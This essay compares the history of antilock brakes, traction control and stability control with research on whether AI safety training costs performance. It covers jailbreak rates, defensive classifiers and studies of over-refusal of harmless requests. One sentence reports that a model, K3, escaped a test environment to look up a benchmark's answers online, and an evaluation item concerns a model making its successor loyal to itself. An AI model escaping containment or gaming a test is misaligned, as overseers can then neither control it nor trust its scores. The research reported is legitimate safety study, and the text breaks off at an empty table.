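In a 1979 paper, Bosch promised "remarkable gains in stopping distance" from antilock brakes. Fifteen years later, NHTSA was trying to persuade drivers not to expect such gains. Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, called it "a serious misconception" that the main purpose of the brakes was to shorten stops. Their main purpose is to keep the car from spinning and let the driver steer while braking hard.

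Between 1988 and 1991 NHTSA tested 12 cars and 2 light trucks with four-wheel antilock systems, switching the systems on and off. Kahane and Dang give the median change in stopping distance on each surface. The last column applies that change to a stop that would take 50 metres with locked wheels.

| Surface | Change with antilock brakes | A 50-metre stop becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 5% shorter | 47.5 metres |
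| Wet asphalt or concrete | 14% shorter | 43 metres |
| Wet Jennite (a road sealant) | 43% shorter | 28.5 metres |
| Wet epoxy (about as slippery as ice) | 10% shorter | 45 metres |
| Gravel | 28% longer | 64 metres |

On gravel, a locked wheel pushes up a pile of stones in front of it that helps stop the car, while a wheel that keeps turning rolls over the stones. Kahane and Dang expected loose snow to have a similar effect, but these tests did not include snow. Later NHTSA tests of newer cars found almost the same loss on gravel, an average of 27.2%, so better electronics had not removed it.

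Antilock brakes therefore worsened braking performance on some surfaces, and the early rear-wheel systems did so on ordinary roads. Three pickup trucks with rear-only systems needed 6% more distance to stop on both dry and wet pavement. This is hard to reconcile with Madison and Riordan's claim that Sure-Track stopped a car at least as quickly as locked wheels on most roads, though the systems and vehicles were different.

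The brakes were much better at their main job, keeping the vehicle under control. In 494 straight-line stops with four-wheel systems switched on, no vehicle turned sideways at all. With the systems off, vehicles slewed in 72 of 88 stops on wet Jennite, and in 11 of those they turned by more than 45 degrees. With the systems on, drivers also got round every bend and lane change while braking as hard as they could, though they were experts who knew what was coming.

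Ordinary drivers' beliefs were less far-fetched than NHTSA's warning suggests. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2* (Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder, 2001) describes a telephone survey of about 3,500 American households that the agency ran in early 1999. About 58% thought antilock brakes shortened stops on dry roads, and the same share thought so for wet roads. They were right about both, although the gain on dry roads is small. The 44% who expected shorter stops on gravel were wrong, and the 41% who expected them on snow probably were too. The survey did not measure how much shorter people expected the stops to be, so we can't tell from it whether they exaggerated the gain on pavement.

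### Fewer crashes, but hardly fewer deaths

The simplest way to test antilock brakes would be to count crashes per car with and without them, but cars with the brakes may cover more miles or have different drivers. NHTSA's researchers therefore used the same kind of comparison as in the agency's later truck study. If R is the number of crashes that the brakes might affect and C the number that they should hardly affect, then

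change in risk = (R with / C with) ÷ (R without / C without) − 1

Kahane used this method on fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993, comparing the first two model years of each car with standard antilock brakes against the last two without. C was the number of cars in fatal collisions between vehicles on dry roads, which the brakes seemed to affect very little. Without antilock brakes, there were 431 cars in run-off-road crashes and 1,021 in the comparison group, a ratio of 0.422. With them, there were 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.540, so fatal run-off-road crashes were 28% more common than expected. On wet roads, the ratio for collisions between vehicles fell from 0.241 to 0.184, a drop of 24%, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

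A 1996 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found a 28% increase in run-off-road crashes. Congress had told NHTSA in 1991 to consider requiring antilock brakes in cars. In July 1996 the agency deferred the requirement indefinitely, largely because the crash data showed no clear net benefit. It had not concluded that the brakes made cars worse or cost too much.

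Studies of crashes from 1995 to 1998 then suggested that the problem had gone away, because the increase was no longer statistically significant. Kahane and Dang questioned this reasoning because the samples were so small that a real increase could easily have gone undetected, and because many models had gained front air bags at about the same time as antilock brakes. By preventing deaths, air bags could reduce the count of fatal crashes and make the brakes look better than they were.

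Their own study covered 1995 to 2007 and adjusted for air bags. For cars, it found these changes:

| Type of crash | Fatal crashes | All police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 1% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Running off the road | 9% more | 1% more |
| Running off a wet, snowy or icy road | 34% more | 13% more |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 13% fewer | 8% more |
| At-fault collision with another vehicle | 4% fewer | 17% fewer |
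| The same, on a wet, snowy or icy road | 12% fewer | 37% fewer |

For light trucks and vans, fatal crashes rose by 1% and all crashes fell by 8%. The 1% changes in fatal crashes, for these vehicles and for cars, are not distinguishable from zero. For cars, the 90% range ran from a 4% reduction in fatal crashes to a 2% increase, which rules out a benefit close to what people expected from the track tests.

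Preventing minor crashes still saves money. Kahane and Dang put the yearly cost of crashes that caused no more than minor injuries at $133 billion in 2006 prices. Cutting that by 7% would save $9.3 billion over the life of the vehicles, or $6.0 billion to $7.6 billion after discounting savings that arrive years later. The brakes added about $382 to a vehicle's price, so equipping all of the roughly 16.5 million new cars and light trucks Americans bought in 2006 would have cost about $6.3 billion. On these figures antilock brakes roughly paid for themselves, even on the cautious assumption that they prevented no serious injuries, so dismissing them in 1990 as a waste of money would have been about as wrong as calling them a lifesaver.

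### Why did more cars leave the road?

One popular explanation is that drivers used the extra control to take more risks. The best-known evidence comes from a Munich taxi company in the 1980s, where some cars had antilock brakes and otherwise similar cars did not. Over about three years, the two groups crashed at about the same rate. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers found that drivers with antilock brakes took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less well, so these drivers seem to have used the added safety to travel faster.

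A Canadian experiment on a closed track similarly found that people who heard about the benefits of antilock brakes and then practised emergency stops with them drove faster than people with ordinary brakes. People who heard about the benefits without practising did not drive significantly faster.

NHTSA looked for the same behaviour on public roads. Researchers stood on bridges over four Ohio highways with laser speed guns and video cameras (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*). They filmed number plates from behind, so drivers could not see the researchers in time to slow down, and used the plates to identify which cars had antilock brakes. Among the 7,464 vehicles sampled, those with antilock brakes averaged 69.9 mph and the others 69.5 mph.

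That difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the site, the road surface and the age of the car. Newer cars went faster and were also more likely to have antilock brakes. The study's text reports no effect among the faster drivers either, but its table lists statistically significant differences among vehicles doing at least 66, 67, 68 or 69 mph. Those comparisons don't appear to allow for the site or the car's age, so the differences may only reflect newer cars going faster.

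Even if the whole 0.4 mph were due to the brakes, it would explain very little. By a common rule of thumb, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed, so 0.4 mph would add about 2%. However, the researchers measured only speed, in daylight, at sites that were mostly straight, so they would have missed drivers who followed other cars too closely or took wet bends too fast.

The results from Munich and Ohio may both be right. A taxi driver spends all day in the same car and earns more by finishing trips sooner. In the telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had antilock brakes, and people can hardly adjust to something they don't know they have. Risk-taking also doesn't explain the pattern of crashes well, because drivers who went faster in the rain should have hit more of the vehicles ahead of them, but antilock brakes helped most in preventing those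 crashes.

Another possible explanation is that drivers misunderstood the pedal. When antilock brakes activate, the pedal may vibrate, and the driver should keep pressing hard. Mazzae and colleagues found that 46% of drivers thought vibration meant something was wrong, while 34% knew it was normal. Only 28% knew that the shortest stop on a smooth, dry road requires pressing as hard as possible. Another 48% chose light pressure, and 16% would have pumped the pedal, which can keep the system from working. Chrysler had worried about a similar misunderstanding in 1971.

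NHTSA, carmakers and insurers began a publicity campaign in 1995 with the slogan "Stomp, stay, and steer". The excess of fatal run-off-road crashes in cars with antilock brakes was 28% before the campaign and 9% afterwards, which fits the idea that drivers were learning to use the brakes. The excess was about the same in old and new cars, so better hardware probably didn't cause the fall. Economists David Harless and George Hoffer found that the early excess was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. In 1993–95 these drivers had 64% more fatal crashes than expected in cars with antilock brakes, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996–98 the excess had gone. This pattern also fits learning, since drunk drivers might well be slowest to learn a new way of braking.

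But a driver who lets go of the brake should hit other cars more often, as well as trees, so letting go can't explain why the harm was concentrated in cars that left the road. Steering is the most likely reason. A panicked swerve does nothing if the front wheels are locked, but with antilock brakes it can take the car off the road. Hard braking on a wet surface also uses up most of the tyres' grip, so even a moderate turn may start a spin. Cars that spin tend to hit things sideways, and fatal side impacts with fixed objects rose by 30% overall and by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads.

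NHTSA's experiments gave this idea only partial support. On a dry test track, researchers pushed a foam car into the path of people who thought they were in a study of normal driving. Some steered too much, but few left the road, and 69% did not brake hard enough to activate the antilock system or lock the wheels. Simulator tests gave similar results. Kahane and Dang concluded in 2009 that they still had no convincing explanation.

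Run-off-road crashes on slippery roads were more common with antilock brakes in four separate groups of cars. One group consisted of models whose makers had later stopped fitting the brakes as standard. This group helps rule out at least one other explanation, that carmakers had simply put the brakes on newer or sportier versions. If that were the cause, later cars without them should not have had fewer of these crashes.

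### Traction control, which makes cars faster

Traction control shows most clearly that a device can both restrain a car and improve its performance. When the driver applies too much power, the driven wheels spin and lose grip. Wheels also lose grip when they lock under braking, which antilock brakes prevent. Traction control detects spinning by comparing wheel speeds, then reduces engine power or brakes the spinning wheel. The wheel regains grip, so the car accelerates faster.

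Buick offered an early version of traction control in 1971. *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (Sivinski, 2011), another NHTSA study, describes its purpose as better acceleration and cornering. A perfect driver would never spin the wheels, and so would gain nothing from it. As with the constrained learning agents, restricting drivers can help when they are not already making the best choice.

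Formula One teams wanted traction control even though they had some of the best drivers in the world. The sport banned it from 1994, along with antilock brakes and other electronic aids, because officials wanted results to depend more on the driver. They allowed traction control again in 2001 because they could not reliably catch teams that hid it in their engine software, then banned it again in 2008 after requiring every team to use the same electronic control unit. The ban is good evidence that traction control improved performance, since a racing series has no need to ban a device that makes cars slower. It doesn't show by how much, though, and a racing car has far more power to spin its wheels than a family car does.

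Traction control also helped safety indirectly. It uses the same wheel sensors and brake valves as antilock brakes, so customers who bought it for better acceleration also paid for parts that stability control would need.

### Stability control

Antilock brakes work only when the driver brakes, whereas ESC compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to spin clockwise, for example, ESC can brake the front left wheel to turn it back. It can also reduce engine power. The driver doesn't have to do anything and often doesn't notice, so ESC is unlikely to be misunderstood the way antilock brakes were.

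Sivinski estimated the effect of electronic stability control (ESC) from American crashes between 1997 and 2009, using low-speed and similar crashes as a control group. The study included only models that went straight from no ESC to standard ESC, because the available data did not show which individual cars had it as an option. This also avoided comparing cautious buyers who chose the option with others who didn't. ESC reduced fatal crash involvements by 23% in cars and 20% in light trucks and vans. It reduced fatal rollovers by 56% in cars and 74% in light trucks and vans.

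Electronic stability control (ESC) reduced crashes of all kinds by 7% for light trucks and vans and by 5% for cars, though the figure for cars was not statistically significant. These reductions were no larger than those from antilock brakes. ESC mostly prevents loss of control, which causes a small share of all crashes but a large share of fatal ones. Antilock brakes mostly prevent collisions between cars on wet roads, which are seldom fatal. Someone who judged both devices by the total number of crashes would think them about equally useful.

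NHTSA had good evidence for ESC before making it compulsory, but its estimates of the benefit later changed. In 2007 it estimated that ESC reduced fatal crash involvements by 14% in cars and 28% in light trucks and vans. Four years later, with data on more models and more crashes, its estimate was much higher for cars and lower for light trucks and vans. Errors of that size did not affect the decision, because either set of figures strongly supported requiring ESC.

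Public embarrassment had persuaded one manufacturer much sooner. Bosch had started the research in 1983, according to its *Driver assistance system*, and ESC went on sale in expensive Mercedes cars in 1995. In 1997 the new Mercedes A-Class, a small family car, tipped over in a Swedish swerving test that journalists called the "elk test". Mercedes responded by fitting ESC, and by autumn 1999 it was standard on all the company's cars, according to Mercedes-Benz's *40 years of assistance systems*. No crash statistics for ESC existed yet, but Mercedes needed to fix a publicized problem with one car and already had a device that could do so.

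Electronic stability control (ESC) spread more slowly in the United States, where fewer than 20% of vehicles sold in model year 2005 had it. An early study by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, found in 2004 that cars with ESC had 35% fewer single-vehicle crashes and SUVs with it had 67% fewer. In 2005 Congress told the agency to write a rule, which it proposed in September 2006 and issued in April 2007. In model year 2007, 53% of new light trucks and vans already had ESC, but only 22% of new cars did.

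The same agency had considered both devices at the request of Congress and decided in opposite ways, and the crash data account for most of the difference. Cost can't explain it. ESC was cheap for a car that already had antilock brakes, but about 40% of new cars in 2005 still lacked them, so their makers had to add both. The rule therefore brought antilock brakes to every new car after all. Kahane and Dang combined their 9% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes with the 36% reduction that NHTSA had found for ESC in 2007:

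1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70

A car with both systems would have about 30% fewer such crashes than a car with neither. ESC more than offset the harm, which nobody had fully explained.

### Motorcycles

Motorcyclists had more reason than car drivers to want antilock brakes, because a motorcycle with a locked front wheel usually falls over. Yet many experienced riders believed they could stop faster without them. In Austrian track tests in the early 2000s, riders tried to stop as quickly as they could with and without antilock brakes. Most braked harder with them, among experienced riders as well as beginners. Antilock brakes let riders safely squeeze as hard as possible, instead of staying well below the limit as they usually do when they know that locking the front wheel means a fall.

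A very skilled rider who has practised on a dry, straight track may still match antilock brakes there. Emergencies on the road come without warning and often on an unfamiliar surface, so the belief that a skilled rider can brake as well without the device could be false in an emergency even if it holds on the track.

Crash figures for antilock brakes are also more encouraging for motorcycles than for cars. Successive American studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that fatal crash rates were roughly a fifth to a third lower for motorcycles with antilock brakes than for the same models without them. The brakes were optional on most of these models, so some of the difference may come from careful riders choosing to buy them. Sivinski avoided this problem in cars by excluding those with optional ESC, but that was harder to do for motorcycles because few had antilock brakes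 as standard at first.

European regulators made antilock brakes mandatory on motorcycles. Bosch, which sells the systems, says the requirement applied to new motorcycles above 125 cubic centimetres from 2016 and to all newly registered ones from 2017, nearly four decades after antilock brakes appeared on the Mercedes S-Class.

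## Do today's AI safety techniques cost performance?

Safety training changes the model itself, so researchers can't switch it off to measure its effect, as NHTSA could with antilock brakes. They instead compare copies of a model from before and after the training. Their experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that crude safety training can badly weaken a model, while careful training preserves most of its ability in maths, coding and general knowledge. Much of the remaining loss in performance comes from refusing harmless requests, which tests of those abilities don't measure.

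### Safety training of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training a model first to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter chat model on worked solutions to hard problems. Huang and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, in five passes through the set.

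They tried two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, the model's reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model discusses the request at length in its reasoning before declining. The table gives average accuracy on three maths and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
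|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal left the model performing worse than it had before its reasoning training. But this is close to a worst case, because it trained the model 5,000 times to stop after one sentence of thought and gave it no practice at solving problems.

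Two other 32-billion-parameter models showed no fixed ratio between gains in safety and losses in reasoning. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by only 1 point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points on the same test and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train a model in this order. They noted that DeepSeek had trained its R1 model differently, using reinforcement learning to improve harmlessness and reasoning at the same time, and that their results might not apply to such methods.

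Their measure of harm also counts some nearly harmless answers. Their example of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word. Refusing that request counts as a gain in safety, but someone learning Spanish would call it a loss of usefulness.

### Three ways to preserve ability

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage comes from whose words the model learns. People or other models usually write the safety examples, so training on them pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. Their remedy has four steps:

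1. Give the model each example's working and ask it to express the reasoning in its own words.
2. Do the same for the final answer.
3. Discard any rewrite that rambles on past 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) or comments on the instructions, and use the original text instead.
4. Train the model on the result in the usual way.

They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal reduced the average to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten version reduced it to 48.7%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. With a different set of examples, STAR-1, rewriting recovered only a fifth of the loss, raising the average from 40.7% to 44.1%. Safety scores after training on rewritten examples stayed within about three points of those after ordinary training.

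Another approach is to change the training step instead of the examples. Training adjusts a model's parameters along a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to move each one. Let g be the direction that most improves safety, and r a direction that strongly affects some general ability. Sun and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove from g the part that lies along r:

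g′ = g − (g·r / r·r) r

Here g·r means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If a model has two parameters, with g = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then g·r is 3, r·r is 1, and g′ is (0, 4). The ability depends only on the first parameter, so the corrected step changes only the second.

In practice, Sun and colleagues use several reference directions, calculated from small sets of general examples and refreshed during training. The protection holds only for small training steps and for abilities that the reference examples represent. The method raised the average improvement over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% on a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 19.7% to 33.0% on one with 8 billion. Those averages combine safety with truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so they don't show how much ability the method preserved.

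A third method restricts how training can change the model. Each layer of a language model contains large grids of numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a grid W and adds to it the product of two thin grids:

new grid = W + BA

If W is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, it holds 16 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they hold 128,000, or 0.8% as many. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that safety training of this kind acts mostly at right angles to the directions the original model relies on, so it interferes little with them.

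They trained each of three models twice on refusals alone, once by changing every parameter and once with LoRA. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the success rate of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

| Model | Measure | Before | All parameters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 70.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
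| | Jailbreaks | 40.1% | 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 54.5 | 9.3 | 53.5 |
| | Jailbreaks | 18.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 56.8 | 6.3 | 53.4 |
| | Jailbreaks | 56.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Blind guessing on four-option questions would score 25, so models that score 9 and 6 are mostly not giving an answer. Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless instructions, so the low scores probably don't reflect lost knowledge. LoRA avoided nearly all of the drop in scores. On a maths test, the Qwen model fell from 71.2 to only 70.2 with LoRA, compared with 60.4 when every parameter could change. However, LoRA gave somewhat weaker protection for two of the three models.

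The methods can also be combined. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on rewritten examples with a form of LoRA, its average safety score rose from 38.3 to 98.7 and its reasoning score went from 57.8 to 59.2, so the safety training did not reduce reasoning performance on those tests.

### Do the gains hold in larger models?

Mou and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues repeated one experiment on s1.1-32B, where ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the average reasoning score from 68.4 to 47.0. With rewriting, the score was 60.1, still 8.3 points below the original. The model trained with rewriting also gave fewer safe answers on one set of jailbreaks, 82.0% compared with 91.6% after ordinary training.

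A different group, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), ran the largest test in *SAVeR²*. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and mixed maths and coding problems in with the harmful requests. They corrected the safety gradient only when it conflicted with the direction that improves reasoning. In the two-parameter example, they would leave a step of (3, 4) alone because it helps reasoning, and change a step of (−3, 4) to (0, 4).

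In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average score on maths, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The gradient correction was only part of the reason the drop was small. Without it, the model scored 2.5 points lower on a maths test and 1.2 points lower on a coding test.

For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the main comparison in *SAVeR²* measures general ability only with MMLU, where the score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The loss is small, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and Huang and colleagues had found some of the heaviest losses in competition maths. The paper's claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax therefore has little support for models of this size, where it would matter most.

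Small differences in any of these studies could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In two parts of their analysis, Xie and colleagues appear to have trained the same model on 600 unrewritten examples, yet it scored 16.4% on a maths test in one and 29.0% in the other, so a difference of one or two points between single runs means little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* concluded in 2025 that the available remedies still left a slight loss, and the newer results suggest the same.

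A model can be both safe and good at reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models. Two of them came from OpenAI, which had presumably done more to make them safe than train them on 1,000 refusals. The comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of that extra safety work.

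### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can make a model less useful without lowering its maths scores. Xie and colleagues tested their models on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. s1.1-7B answered all of them before safety training, but only about half after ordinary training on either the DirectRefusal or the STAR-1 dataset.

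Training on fewer examples did not stop the model from refusing harmless questions. Ten examples from STAR-1 made the model about as safe as 1,000 did, but the model then answered only 30% of the harmless questions. A third set, R1-ACT, includes harmless requests that the model should assess and then answer, and a model trained on the full set answered 81% of the harmless questions.

The same problem weakens the results in *SAVeR²*. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 4.7% to 47.7%, averaged over three test sets. Adding harmless examples to the training data lowered the rate to 22.3%, still almost five times the original. The model with the good maths and coding scores appears to be the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores are the same. Its maths scores held up because maths problems rarely sound dangerous enough to refuse.

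### Unequal costs across languages

Users who don't write in English seem to lose more. Yoon and colleagues, who compared four models with copies that had no refusal mechanism, also translated their harmless but dangerous-sounding questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The models had 27 to 72 billion parameters, and each answered 300 questions per language. For a language L, the extra cost is

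extra cost = cost in L − cost in English

where cost is again the share of comparisons won by the copy without safeguards.

In most cases, the safeguards reduced usefulness more in other languages than in English. In many languages, they also missed more harmful requests in the researchers' tests while doing more to spoil answers to harmless ones. This is surprising because a safeguard that rarely activates might be expected to do little damage. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers but still lost more usefulness with most of the models. Qwen3 seemed to lose little usefulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed to activate.

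The size of these gaps is uncertain. With 300 questions, chance alone can move a share near 50% by about 6 points either way. AI models translated the questions and judged the answers, and the judge may be less reliable outside English. Removing the refusal mechanism could also have damaged the model more in some languages than in others, so Yoon and colleagues compared both versions on ordinary tasks and repeated the safety training from scratch on matched models. They attribute the disparity to the safety training. If they are right, a developer who tests mainly in English will underestimate how much safety training reduces performance for most of the world.

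### Changing what the model learns from

Developers can also try to make a model safer before it learns to chat. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, about 1% of that text was invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a tempting choice and behaves well. Each model then had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations, such as whether to make its successor loyal to itself.

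The unmodified model picked the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. On topics the documents did not cover, the share fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after ordinary chat and safety training. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining worked almost as well, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model.

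After chat training, average scores on seven ability tests were 49% for the unmodified model, 45% with the documents added throughout, and 47% with them added late. The researchers call this a minimal safety tax, but the 4-point drop is about 8% of the unmodified model's score, and scores on some tests fell much more. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work, so guessing scores 50%. Its score fell from 66% to 55% with the documents added throughout, and to 58% or 63% with them added late. Each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers trained each version once and can't say how much of the drop was chance.

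In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose files anyone can download and run. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model has the same base as its predecessor, K3, and differs mainly in later training, so much of the effect on hacking ability may have come from removing the tasks.

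Moonshot measured the result on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. Moonshot said it did not want to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, the uncut version would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's model, and the released version was slightly worse.

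### When is a lost ability a cost?

Whether the missing 9.5 points count as a loss of performance depends on who would have used the capability. The technique is meant to keep it from criminals, but companies testing their own software for flaws also lose something useful. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old systems that get little attention. Most other users would never notice the difference. As with the limits on learning agents, a lower score on a test that doesn't measure harm can accompany a better result overall.

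An unintended loss of other skills is easier to classify, because nobody wants it. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro kept its general coding ability. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But the comparison with the uncut version covers only hacking, so the cuts could still have made K3.1 Pro slightly worse at coding.

Removing an ability from a model removes it for every user. A company that runs a model on its own servers can instead decide whether to allow each request. Moonshot did not have that option for an open model, because it can't control or recall the files once people have downloaded them.

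### Safeguards around the model

Developers usually screen individual requests with a classifier, a second model that checks both the requests and the main model's answers and blocks anything that looks dangerous. The classifier doesn't change the main model's abilities, but it requires extra computing and blocks some harmless requests by mistake.

Anthropic's first prototype of classifiers to block jailbreaks withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing. Both problems have shrunk quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which the company published in early 2025, describes an improved version that cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. That version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and required 23.7% more computing.

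A January 2026 successor refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and increased computing by about 1%. Most of the saving in computing came from checking exchanges in two stages. The first test reads internal activity that the main model computes anyway, so it adds very little computing, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier.

Even a very low error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 100 out of every million requests are dangerous and the classifier catches 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.05% of the rest, it blocks about 500 harmless requests, or about five for every dangerous one it catches. The average user hardly notices, but the mistakes probably affect mostly biologists, security engineers and others whose ordinary work resembles the forbidden topics.

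Developers can also make each mistake less costly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The expected loss from false alarms is

loss = false alarm rate × loss per false alarm

If refusing a harmless request loses the whole value of an answer, and having a weaker model answer it loses only a tenth, the developer can tolerate ten times as many false alarms for the same total loss. The classifier can then be more sensitive and catch more dangerous requests. This works only if the weaker model is too weak to do much harm. The tenth is also an assumption, and when only the stronger model can solve a hard problem, the user loses the whole value either way.

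### Can safety training improve performance?

Some alignment researchers think the idea of an alignment tax is too pessimistic, because some techniques make a model both safer and more capable. They call this a negative alignment tax. Their main example is training on human feedback, which makes chat models far more useful than the base models they come from. If researchers found more techniques like this, companies would adopt them out of self-interest, much as drivers bought traction control because it made their cars accelerate better.

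Critics reply that a safety-trained model shouldn't be compared with its base model. Suppose a base model scores 50 for usefulness, a model trained only to be helpful scores 80, and one trained to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests scores 77. The last model scores 27 points higher than the base model, but a company choosing what to sell would compare it with the helpful-only model, which scores 3 points higher still. Training on human feedback may therefore improve performance overall even if the part that teaches refusal reduces it.

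*SAVeR²* has the same ambiguity in its results. After safety training, its 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 1.5 points higher on general tests, and its 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.5 points higher. But the training included maths and coding problems, which should raise such scores by themselves. The models should be compared with ones trained on the maths and coding problems alone.

A safety technique that improves a model can still impose a tax if the company would have improved the model more by spending the same money directly on capability. Techniques that make AI more useful may also speed up its development and spread, and may hide a model's faults instead of removing them. Dangerous systems could remain easier to build than safe ones, even as safe ones improve.

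Proponents of the idea accept some of this. They agree that many techniques serve both purposes depending on how developers use them, but think safety and capability may be inseparable in others. One candidate is having an AI agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. A critic can again answer that checking whether a plan will work takes less time than checking whether it will work and is also ethical. For adoption, the dispute matters only when a company can easily leave the safety part out, in which case the relevant figure is the 3-point loss rather than the 27-point gain.

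### Does expected cost decide what developers adopt?

Researchers often assume that the belief that safety techniques reduce performance has influenced whether developers adopt them. *Alignment Pretraining* makes this assumption without offering evidence about what developers have done. The assumption is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Anthropic's classifiers are some evidence that a technique's drawbacks affect when and in what form a company adopts it. The company had a working prototype but kept working to reduce refusals and computing use before it used classifiers to protect a major model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Similarly, developers of human feedback training measured the loss in performance and then reduced it.

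Moonshot's decision suggests the opposite, since the company measured a loss, published it and released the weaker model. The loss may not have mattered much, because few customers choose a model for its ability to attack software. Moonshot also had other reasons to be careful. Baptista notes that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. K3 had also drawn scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

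The clearest case of a company holding back a working technique is OpenAI's watermark for ChatGPT, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's word choices that lets a detector recognise its text. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the watermark had been ready for about a year. OpenAI's tests had found that it did not make the answers worse. But in a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI added a watermark and a competitor did not.

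OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said that people could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text, and that detection might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Both concerns are reasonable, so the survey may not have been decisive. If it was, OpenAI held the watermark back because it expected to lose customers. Some of them presumably valued ChatGPT because nobody could tell they had used it.

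## What changed practitioners' minds

Several of these delays have ended, and the events just before they ended are a clue to their causes. The table compares nine techniques. "Workable" is the first year a version did its job without a serious drawback. "Default" is the year the technique became standard at a large company or in most new products. "No evidence" marks a gap in the record.

| Technique | Believed cost | Measured cost | Workable | Default | Just before the change |
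|---|---|---|---|---|---|
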